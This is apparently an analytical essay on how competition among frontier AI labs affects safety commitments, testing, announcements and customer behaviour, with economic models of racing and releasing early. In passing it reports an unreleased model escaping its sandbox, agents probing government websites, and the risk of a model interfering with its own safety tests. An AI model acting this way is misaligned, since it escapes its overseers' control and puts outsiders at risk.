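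OpenAI's Sam Altman called Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos to security researchers "clearly incredible marketing," according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, disagreed with Altman about Mythos, writing in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that software makers needed time to prepare.

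The flaws were real and attackers could have used them, though the announcement was surely good marketing too. How much the restriction hurt Anthropic is less clear. According to mythos.one, Anthropic released a public model of the same class within about nine weeks, and that model passed risky requests to a weaker one. The delay gave defenders little time, since by May OpenAI had a model roughly as good at hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

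### Limits on capability

In the second half of 2026, the labs began to compete over slowing down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for labs to slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards. Six days later, Amodei (2026) made a similar call in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI paused training again late that month, after its agents probed government websites.

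Stopping work on its best model puts a lab at a disadvantage if rivals keep going, but outsiders can't see what a lab is training. In *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (BFM.ru, 2026), the experts interviewed doubted that OpenAI would really give its competitors time to catch up, and suspected that publicity was part of the motive. The pause may also have been less of a sacrifice than it appeared, because computers that are not training a model can serve customers instead. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier in September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power.

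Amodei's own commitment was less demanding but easier to check. He promised outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access to Anthropic that employees have, so that they could report incidents and confirm that the company kept its promises. By November some evaluators had started work. This makes Anthropic's other promises more believable, because somebody independent could catch the company breaking them.

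In late November, Pachocki proposed limits that all labs would share, based partly on perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text in the first stage of training. If the model gives probability *p* to the word or piece of a word that comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in eight has an average loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so labs would agree not to go below a certain level until they could show adequate safeguards.

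Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, admitting that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned the idea into a public proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to loosen the limits only as safeguards improved. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to promise the same. But as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they didn't say where the first limit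 should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Until somebody settles those questions, OpenAI gives up very little by making the promise, and less than it gave up by publishing the figures.

Anthropic replied on December 4, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it alone as a limit, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab that reached the limit could put its spare computing power into that stage, and its model would keep getting more capable while its loss stayed the same.

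Both labs supplied their own figures. To compare the models, outsiders would need to run them on the same text, and even a small choice, such as how to split words into pieces, changes the perplexity. By early December, the exchange had led to two disclosures, but neither lab had agreed to obey a limit.

### Do rivals copy good practice or good publicity?

In each of the four cases a rival did something similar, and in three the first lab had made a real sacrifice. This supports Amodei's claim that labs can push one another to improve safety. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because labs with similar models face similar dangers and pressure from the same governments, so the rivals might have acted anyway. Much of the direct evidence about recruits comes from Amodei himself.

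Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the labs closely, raises two objections in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits. He also argues that a lab has to stay near the front to have the most influence, so it draws others into a race for capability as well as safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because even the best current practice is inadequate. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that leading gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field, and that a lab in second place can still set an example.

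Amodei's race depends partly on the publicity that critics see in safety announcements, because rivals can't copy a practice they haven't heard of and recruits can't reward a lab for it. But when people can't tell a good safeguard from one that merely sounds good, labs gain as much from copying either. Anyone could test ChatGPT agent's filters by attacking them, so OpenAI had a reason to make them work. A lab has less reason to act on a promise about superintelligence until someone can check whether the lab is keeping it.

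### Racing to the Precipice

Even if labs copy one another's safeguards, competition could lead all of them to take too little care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model resembles Hill and Stein's, except that haste can cause a disaster for everyone rather than a worse paper.

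Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. When *µ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

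Suppose two teams are bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both are completely safe, each has a 0.5 chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But it also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The loss cancels the gain, so both teams stay completely safe.

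Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team knows it will probably lose unless it takes risks. In this example, Armstrong and colleagues' formula sets a team's safety level at half its capability, so a winner with a capability of 1.6 would choose a safety level of 0.8 and have a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. Averaged over the winner's possible capabilities, the chance is one in three.

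If both teams know everything, the gap between their capabilities decides how much risk the leader takes. Suppose the leader's capability is 1.6 and its rival's is 1.3. If the leader's safety level were 0.5, the rival would overtake it by choosing a level just under 0.2, because a 20 percent chance of success is better than losing. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own level to 0.3, the size of the gap. The rival would then have to give up all safety to catch up, which isn't worth doing. The leader wins, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

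More generally, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the formulas to several cases.

| Teams | *µ* | *e* | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

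Teams that know neither their own strength nor their rivals' are safest in every row. But learning their rivals' strength doesn't always raise the risk above what it is when teams know only their own. It lowers the risk in the third row, where capability matters little and the rivals are less hostile. It also helps whenever the leader discovers that it is far ahead, since it can then be completely safe without losing the race. Knowledge is most dangerous when teams learn that they are close.

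### Does the model describe today's labs?

The result depends on the strong assumptions that there is a single race with one winner and that no team can revise its choice. It also depends on assuming that every precaution slows a team down, that teams know each other's capabilities either exactly or not at all, and that a disaster is equally bad for every team, however small its part in it.

Anthropic and OpenAI instead release models every few months, and both earn billions even when the other is ahead, so losing one round is far from a disaster. Precautions can also make a product better. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, suggested that teams may need some safety for their AI to work in the real world at all. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this, since customers don't want an agent that ignores their instructions. The model fits better if AI that improves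 itself could turn a small lead into a permanent one, as many at the labs now expect.

The model also suggests that the perplexity figures carry a risk, because each lab now knows more precisely how close its rival is, and in the model this usually leads hostile teams to cut corners. Still, labs need to know roughly where the others stand to have a shared limit, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The model's warning would not apply if the figures led to an agreement that outsiders could enforce, since the labs would no longer be choosing their safety levels alone. The worst outcome would be for the labs to publish the figures without reaching an agreement.

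### Evidence of pressure on testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3 before its planned release, while testers of GPT-4 had had six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can speed up known tests, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

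Labs also published some safety reports late or not at all that year.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Safety report | The lab's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking the promise it had made in Seoul. Google said it was keeping its commitments. When a lab reports its safety tests late, people use the model for weeks before outsiders can judge whether the tests were adequate, though the delay doesn't prove that the lab skipped them.

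Some frameworks let a lab loosen its safety requirements when a rival is careless. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to relax its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's policy already contained a similar provision. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Kaplan told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to keep such a commitment alone while competitors raced ahead.

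This is the clearest evidence of competition weakening a safety commitment, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. The pledge was also the most burdensome part of the first safety framework. Rivals had copied the practice of publishing a framework, but too few had accepted the same duty to stop, so Anthropic did not keep it. Its defense is partly reasonable, because a careful lab that stops alone may leave the lead to a careless one, but no lab will stop if they all reason this way.

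Two more examples come from February 5, 2026, when Anthropic moved its release 15 minutes ahead of OpenAI's. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model to debug the software used to test it, partly because time was short. It acknowledged that a model with bad aims could interfere with its own tests. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. If so, the release could also have broken a new California law. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

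Some staff have described the pressure. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that September, warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged its current models low-risk but put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) noted that Amodei made the call days after a resignation over safety. People who resign in protest are not typical employees, but they know things that outsiders can't see.

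Competition clearly affects safety work, but it doesn't always override safety concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. However, OpenAI made these decisions after embarrassing incidents, when carelessness had become damaging to the company.

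### Pressure to announce and pressure to release

Announcing a result and releasing a model carry different risks. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof two days after Pachocki had called for a slowdown, which 吕 took as a sign that the company was braking and accelerating at once. But the proof came from an internal model, and publishing the proof didn't let anyone misuse the model. The rush hurt how mathematicians were credited and how well the proof was explained. It affects safety only indirectly, because a lab that wants to keep announcing such results has to keep training and running stronger models.

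The shortened tests of o3 came from pressure to release. A lab under that pressure puts its users, and anyone those users might harm, at risk from a model the lab doesn't fully understand. The remedy is to delay access, which a lab can do without giving up publicity. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly but let only selected organizations use it. OpenAI went ahead with its September conference without GPT-6.1 Astra.

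The two kinds of pressure combine when a lab needs a release to support an announcement. Google's claim of top benchmark scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro was more convincing because people could try the model, and the "experimental" label let Google release it three weeks before publishing a safety report.

Delaying a release doesn't prevent accidents that happen before it, however. The model that escaped OpenAI's sandbox was not yet on sale. Preventing these accidents requires better containment or slower training, and a lab has to decide on both before it has anything to announce.

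## How does the logic change when the asset is a product?

Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, separate science from commercial technology by how researchers are rewarded for a discovery. Scientists earn a living by disclosing their findings and getting credit for them. A company earns money from useful knowledge that its competitors lack, so it has reason to keep that knowledge private. Two people could run the same experiment and still count as a scientist and a technologist because they are paid in different ways.

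Nine years earlier, Dasgupta and David had argued in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology* (1985) that the two groups' aims partly conflict, and that science therefore needs public subsidies. A patent is a compromise in which inventors must publish how an invention works in return for control over who uses it. Weissmann's group worked in both systems at once, applying for a patent on its interferon work and publishing in *Nature*.

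Frontier labs disclose and withhold at the same time. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof but kept the model that found it, which it called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra," according to Mills. In Merton's account, scientists give up a valuable finding in exchange for recognition. OpenAI got the credit by giving up a theorem that nobody would have bought, while keeping a model it could sell later.

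Biologists would expect more disclosure, since Vale and Hyman's standard covers methods as well as results. Mathematicians have never asked for disclosure of methods, because they can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. That custom did little harm when the method was somebody's intuition, but a model could prove many other theorems, and outsiders who are given only the proof can't use the model to find them.

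### A finding and a product compared

| | Scientific finding | AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Is a second arrival worth anything? | Very little for a proof, more for an experiment | Yes, if it is better, cheaper or different |
| How long does the reward last? | Often a lifetime or longer | Until customers find something better |
| Who checks the claim? | Other specialists | Customers, outside testers and the lab |
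| Who repairs the faults? | Usually other scientists, over years | The lab, sometimes within days |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly researchers who rely on the finding | Customers, and people who never chose to use it |

Strevens's main argument for rewarding only the winner doesn't apply to products, because of the difference in the first row. A second good AI model adds a lot to the first, because it gives customers an alternative and pushes prices down. Customers also have no reason to follow the priority rule. Someone choosing a coding assistant wants the one that works best for the money, regardless of when its maker first demonstrated the ability.

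A company that tries a model on its own work soon learns whether the model can do that work, which is more than it would learn from a benchmark score. But customers are poor at detecting rare failures. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one session out of 10,000. A business that runs 20 sessions a day would go 500 days, on average, before it saw a failure. A lab that serves 10 million sessions a day would have a thousand failures daily, so it could know about a problem that hardly any single customer would notice.

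How easily a model can be repaired depends on where it runs. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer overnight. If a company publishes a model's weights, people can keep using the old, faulty copy. Protein structures are harder to repair than either, because the work usually has to start again.

The contrast in the last row is a matter of degree. A false medical finding can hurt patients, while a faulty chatbot answer may only waste a few minutes. But an AI agent acts directly on files, accounts and websites, some of which belong to people who have no dealings with the lab.

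### Does it pay to be first to market?

In business research, the first-mover advantage is the benefit of entering a market before anyone else. The first company may keep a technical lead, buy up scarce supplies before rivals can, or win customers who later find it costly to switch. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) also describes four disadvantages of moving first. Later companies can copy what the first one paid to develop. They can wait until it is clear which technology works and what customers want. A new technology can give them a chance to enter the market, and the first company may be slow to adapt.

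Copying has already mattered in AI. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most language models. They got the scientific credit for it, but OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, which attracted the customers.

Montgomery and Lieberman recall in *First mover (dis)advantages* that their paper grew out of disagreements over lunch in the summer of 1986. Others took the paper as support for moving first, but UCLA Anderson Review's *How first mover advantage once unquestioned lost its grip* calls Lieberman "arguably the field's loudest skeptic."

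When Golder and Tellis published *Pioneer Advantage* in 1993, studies seemed to show that pioneers had a large advantage, holding about 30 percent of their markets on average. Golder and Tellis doubted this because the main databases covered only companies that had survived and relied on those companies to say whether they had been pioneers. In one database, 52 percent said they had been.

Golder and Tellis went back to articles and books written when each market was new. They studied 50 kinds of product and identified the first seller in 36 of them. They also looked at early leaders, the companies with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. These companies entered an average of 13 years after the first sellers.

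| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | More than half |

In business, as in science, success seems to attract credit for being first. MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, six years before IBM released one, but many people remember Apple as the pioneer, much as economists remember Schelling for a model that Sakoda had published first. Trommer's Red Letter was the first light beer, 14 years ahead of Miller Lite.

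Part of the gap in the table comes from how Golder and Tellis chose the companies. They picked early leaders because those companies were already ahead, so it isn't surprising that many stayed ahead. The comparison doesn't prove that waiting is a good strategy, because many late entrants never led their markets. The figures for pioneers are harder to dismiss, because two of the three samples favored pioneers by design, and even the pioneers that survived had an average market share of only 19 percent.

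Most of the products were household goods, such as chewing gum and video recorders, so the percentages may not carry over to AI. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* gives a better idea of when being first helps. It reports that pioneers do worse where customers care most about quality and where later technology is much better than what the pioneer started with. Both conditions hold for AI models, which suggests any advantage from being first will be small.

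OpenAI is often described as the first mover in AI chatbots, but other companies sold chatbots before ChatGPT. By Golder and Tellis's definitions, OpenAI looks more like an early leader, which is a better position than first mover.

### Do AI customers stay?

The best evidence on consumers comes from card payments. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, used data on 174 million American consumers and found that about 2.9 percent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Nearly all of them paid $30 a month or less. Depending on the provider, only 20 to 45 percent of customers were still paying after a year.

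OpenAI kept the most customers after a year, at 45 percent, followed by xAI at 33, Anthropic at 30 and Google at 25, according to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), a Chinese summary of the research. Netflix and Spotify each kept nearly 70 percent. Nearly a quarter of OpenAI's new customers left within a month, and the rest then left at about 5 percent a month, so much of the loss comes from people who tried the service and didn't want it.

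Customers also respond to new models. In months when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of people switching to it or resubscribing rose by about 25 percent, and it was still 23 percent higher the month after. If these are proportional increases, as seems likely, a lab that normally gained 4 people out of every 100 would gain 5. Customers respond even more to price. Egan and colleagues' model implies that a provider that raised its price by 10 percent would lose 46 percent of its paying customers.

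A lab can therefore win customers by being first with a better model, but it has to keep doing so. Egan and colleagues conclude that competition will hold prices down unless models come to differ much more in quality. That exception matters to a lab that expects to pull far ahead, because a large lead would let it charge more.

Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that the card data leave out free users and business contracts. The data also can't show why anyone left. According to CBS News, the American bank PNC found in its own data that AI subscriptions lasted seven months on average, and described them as "getting stickier." The true average is probably longer, because many of the subscriptions had presumably not ended yet.

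Businesses bring in much of the labs' revenue. Ramp, which manages business expenses, tracks which of its American customers pay for AI. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that 34.4 percent of them paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led. By October the figures were 44.8 and 40.6 percent, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Anthropic overtook OpenAI among these customers even though it had released Claude after ChatGPT. Ramp's customers include many technology companies and few very large ones, so the whole market may look different.

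It is less clear whether Anthropic took those customers from OpenAI. Before Anthropic moved ahead, Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reported that each lab lost around 4 percent of its business customers a month, and argued that large numbers could not be leaving one for the other. At that rate, about 61 percent would remain after a year, a larger share than any of the four providers keeps among consumers. In May, however, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. The switching may have come later, or some of those businesses may have kept paying their old vendor too, since more than half of the businesses that used either OpenAI or Anthropic used both.

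A business that pays two labs can shift its spending whenever one releases a better model. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) describes such a shift in the summer, when OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers. Ramp's economist, Kharazian, attributed it to a popular new OpenAI model and a disappointing one from Anthropic. A third company, SpaceXAI, increased its share of Ramp's businesses from about 4 to 6.3 percent in October alone. The average price of a million tokens fell 21 percent in a month, though this could be partly because customers chose cheaper models.

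Switching gets harder once a business has built its own software on a lab's tools. Marshall (2026) reports in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that in August, 52 of 75 businesses that used OpenAI's tools for building agents made them their main platform, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's. The sample is small, but it suggests that counting paying customers may understate how attached some of them are to OpenAI.

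A lead in ability can disappear quickly too. OpenAI roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability within about a month, so it must have been close behind already. Little systematic evidence exists on how long such leads usually last. By comparison, half of the pioneers that Golder and Tellis studied in markets that began after the Second World War led for at least five years.

### Announcing a product before customers can use it

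A company that fears losing customers to a rival can tell them that a better product is coming, which economists call a preannouncement. Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) studies preannouncements in markets where a product is worth more to each user when more people have compatible ones, as with telephones or computer systems.

Suppose a business needs a system for the next three years. The one on sale today is worth 10 a year to it, or 30 in total. A new one, due in a year, will be worth 18 a year for the remaining two years, or 36 in total. If both cost the same, the business will wait if it knows about the new system and buy the old one if it doesn't.

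Farrell and Saloner argue that this choice affects everyone else. Each business that waits will add to the number of users on the new system, which makes waiting more attractive to the next business. An early announcement can therefore decide which system wins. The overall effect on users is ambiguous, because people who wait get a better product, but people who already own the old one find that nobody is joining them.

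In their model the company tells the truth, but Levy (1996), in *Vaporware*, asked when a company would profit from lying. Vaporware is software that a company promises but doesn't deliver on time. In Levy's model, two companies sell almost identical products, and one of them will release an upgrade at date 3, 4 or 5. Customers don't know which date it will be. They would rather buy from a company that is about to upgrade, so the upgrading company gains by promising date 3 even if it can't meet that date.

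When date 3 passes without an upgrade, customers realize that the company lied. How much this hurts the company depends on what they conclude. If they decide that a company that missed date 3 will probably not deliver until date 5, a company that could have delivered at date 4 is better off telling the truth from the start. A company that needs until date 5 loses nothing by being caught, so it lies. Levy describes a successful lie as a company "cashing in on its reputation," since customers who have caught it once will be less willing to believe it again.

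A company can also aim a false promise at competitors. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* describes an established company that falsely announces a product so that a rival will decide not to develop one.

Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao studied 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47 percent arrived more than three months late. Most programmers underestimate how long their work will take, so lateness alone is weak evidence of lying. Even so, Kevin Hendricks and Vinod Singhal found that among 101 companies that had missed a launch date, announcing the delay cut a company's market value by about 5 percent on average.

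In June 2024 Apple showed a more capable AI version of its assistant, Siri, and it advertised the new version when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. In March 2025 it delayed the features and withdrew the advertisements. Customers sued for false advertising. *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn't deliver* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Apple agreed in May 2026 to pay $250 million without admitting wrongdoing. Apple had still not delivered the promised overhaul. Investors sued separately over the fall in Apple's share price.

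### Do results from internal models work the same way?

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof days after launching GPT-6 Astra. It didn't sell the stronger internal model, but anyone who heard the news could infer that a better product was probably coming.

In Farrell and Saloner's model, some customers would respond to the announcement by waiting for the new product. A person who pays by the month has little reason to wait, since they can use today's model now and the next one when it arrives. The announcement is more likely to keep existing customers from leaving. Someone tempted by Anthropic, for example, might stay with OpenAI another month or two to see what it releases. The announcement should matter most to a business choosing a platform to build on for several years. This is all inference, since nobody seems to have measured how announcing such results affects customers' choices.

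A result from an internal model is more credible than Apple's demonstration was, because mathematicians can check it. But a customer with an ordinary subscription will get far less computing power than OpenAI used for its proof, even if it releases the same model. 吕 argues that OpenAI has to show the market that its abilities will turn into business software, coding agents and research tools, and a theorem is only indirect evidence of that.

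A lab also takes less risk with its reputation. OpenAI gave no release date for the model, so it couldn't miss one, and customers couldn't accuse it of selling them something on a false promise. The penalty in Levy's model doesn't apply here, because customers catch a lie only when the promised date passes. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher does have a date, which makes it much closer to a traditional preannouncement.

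Among frontier labs, a result may attract competitors, which is the opposite of the effect *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* describes. A promised product can discourage a rival that would need years and a lot of money to enter the market, but frontier labs already have the models and the computers. The rumor about Anthropic, for example, drew in OpenAI. It also reduced the uncertainty about whether the attempt was worthwhile, a benefit that Montgomery and Lieberman say later entrants enjoy.

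### Releasing now and repairing later

Software companies often release a product with known faults and fix them afterward. The earlier worked example can show how this affects the pressure to hurry. In it, a scientist in a winner-take-all race did best to publish at a quality of 0.625 when the discount rate *r* and the rival's rate of publishing *h* added up to 0.6.

That example treated quality at publication as final. Suppose instead that a lab can repair half of any shortfall as soon as it has released the product, at no cost. A product that would have stayed at 0.6 ends up at 0.8. Quality after the repair is 1 − ½e^(−*m*), where *m* is the number of years the lab worked before release, so the expected reward is

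e^(−(*r* + *h*)*m*) × (1 − ½e^(−*m*))

This is largest when e^(−*m*) equals 2(*r* + *h*)/(1 + *r* + *h*), which is 1.2/1.6, or 0.75. The best quality at release falls to 0.25, and the lab reaches it in three and a half months instead of a year.

Repairs then raise the quality from 0.25 to 0.625, the same quality the product would have had at release if the lab couldn't repair it later. The lab uses the ability to make repairs entirely to release sooner. Customers get the product about eight months earlier, which is worth something, but they start with a much worse version and don't end up with a better one. Without a rival, the lab would still release early, but at a quality of 0.82.

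The result changes if a bad release drives customers away. Suppose the share who leave for good equals the shortfall in quality at release, so that a product released at quality 0.25 loses three-quarters of its customers before the lab can fix it. Multiplying the expected reward by 1 − e^(−*m*), the share who stay, raises the best release quality to about 0.70, which is higher than if the lab could make no repairs.

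Irreversible harm has a similar effect, provided the lab pays for it. If an agent leaks medical records, the lab can fix the fault but can't undo the leak. Let the cost of lasting harm be *D* times the shortfall, in units where a perfect product is worth 1. The best release point is then where e^(−*m*) equals 0.375/(0.5 + *D*).

| What happens after release | Best quality at release | Time before release |
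|---|---|---|
| The lab can't repair anything | 0.625 | 12 months |
| The lab repairs half the shortfall | 0.25 | 3.5 months |
| It repairs half, but some customers leave first | 0.70 | 15 months |
| It repairs half, but pays for lasting harm (*D* = 0.5) | 0.625 | 12 months |
| It repairs half, but pays for lasting harm (*D* = 2.5) | 0.875 | 25 months |

If other people bear all the harm, *D* is zero in the lab's calculation, however large the harm is, and the lab still does best to release at 0.25. This is the most important difference from a rushed proof, where the harm is mostly lost time and falls mostly on other mathematicians.

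The numbers are invented, and real repairs cost money and sometimes cause new faults, but the example helps show when haste is reasonable. If a model writes clumsy emails, a lab loses little by releasing it and improving it the next month. Users may point out problems that the lab's testers missed. But if a model might delete a customer's files or help somebody make a weapon, a later fix protects only the people the model hasn't already harmed.

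Whether the fear of losing customers is enough to slow a lab down depends on who the customers are. Consumers leave easily but come back for a better model, so a lab that disappoints them can hope to win most of them back with its next release. Losing a large business is more serious. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of the businesses on Ramp provide 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn there. A lab that depends on so few customers has good reason to avoid faults they would notice, but less reason to worry about faults that hurt only outsiders.

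### When a supplier races its customers

A frontier lab sells researchers a tool that can do some of their research, and it can use a better version of that tool than it sells. It can therefore compete with its customers for discoveries, which a microscope maker doesn't normally do. Mills asks what happens when a lab can also put far more resources into a problem than the scientists who pay it.

A lab can sometimes make more money by competing with a customer than by serving one. OpenAI's $200-a-month plan costs $2,400 a year. If being first to solve a famous problem were worth $50 million to a lab, the invented figure used earlier for the Navier–Stokes search, that would equal a year's fees from almost 21,000 subscribers. The lab would have to lose that many researchers for a year before the lost fees outweighed the gain from beating one of them. Few problems are famous enough to be worth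 that much, so the danger of being raced by a supplier is small for most researchers and greatest for those working on the best-known questions.

Dasgupta and David's contrast helps explain why the Navier–Stokes dispute was so bitter. Scientists normally decide when to disclose their work, and until then they share it with people who follow the same customs. Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts were on a competitor's computers, and the two mathematicians could not confirm that nobody had looked at them. 吕 notes that the industry has no settled rules for showing that a lab's result is independent of work its users did on its platform.

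Competition between labs protects researchers from high prices, but it does little to protect them from a supplier that can see their drafts and also announces its own results. A mathematician who stops trusting OpenAI can move to Anthropic, which also announces mathematical results. They could instead run a model with published weights on their own computers, where no supplier can see their drafts. That model would usually be less capable than the strongest ones their rivals could buy.

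## Which rules could make early announcements less harmful?

Mathematicians can press for rules on how AI labs announce results, even though switching to another supplier won't stop a lab from racing them. Science already has some rules like this, and most of them work because scientists need journals, which can refuse their papers.

### What can journals do?

Journals often reject a paper because another team has already published the same result. In January 2018, PLOS Biology promised to stop doing this and gave beaten teams six months from the rival's publication or preprint to submit their own paper. Its staff editors argued in *The importance of being second* (2018) that two teams reaching the same result independently is even better evidence than a repeat study commissioned later. The publisher extended the policy to all its journals in 2020, according to PLOS's *making strides in research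 reporting* (2021). The second paper must be at least as rigorous as the first, and PLOS Biology's *Journal Information* rules out "placeholder studies," so a team can't use the policy to rush out a thin paper.

In the earlier worked example, a scientist whose rival would take two years on average, and who got nothing for coming second, did best to publish after one year at a quality of 0.625. Suppose instead that a beaten team gets six more months to finish and then earns 79 percent of what a winner would get for the same work, in line with Hill and Stein's estimate for citations. The best plan is then to work for 1.8 years and reach a quality of 0.84. Shortening the grace period to one month lowers the quality only to 0.83. The promise to publish matters much more than the length of the grace period, which mainly gives the beaten team time to improve its paper.

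The real effect is probably smaller, because most losing projects in the protein archive got published anyway. Scientists underestimate their chances of publishing, so the policy may help mainly by correcting their fears. It also can't do much about the citation penalty, which came mostly from publishing in a lesser journal, unless *Science* and *Nature* make the same promise. Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation supports rewarding second place, but the direct evidence is anecdotal. *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped* (Kim and Corn, 2018), written by the leaders of a winning and a losing team, describes submitting the second paper within days of the first one's publication. Both leaders approve of the policy. Nobody seems to have measured whether scientists who know about it take more time.

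Registered reports address the temptation to use small samples or hide disappointing results. The journal reviews the question and methods before the scientist collects any data, and promises to publish the study whatever the result. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that 44 percent of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 percent of ordinary papers. Scientists may choose this format for riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. However, the first review can take months, and a scientist who fears a rival may not want to wait.

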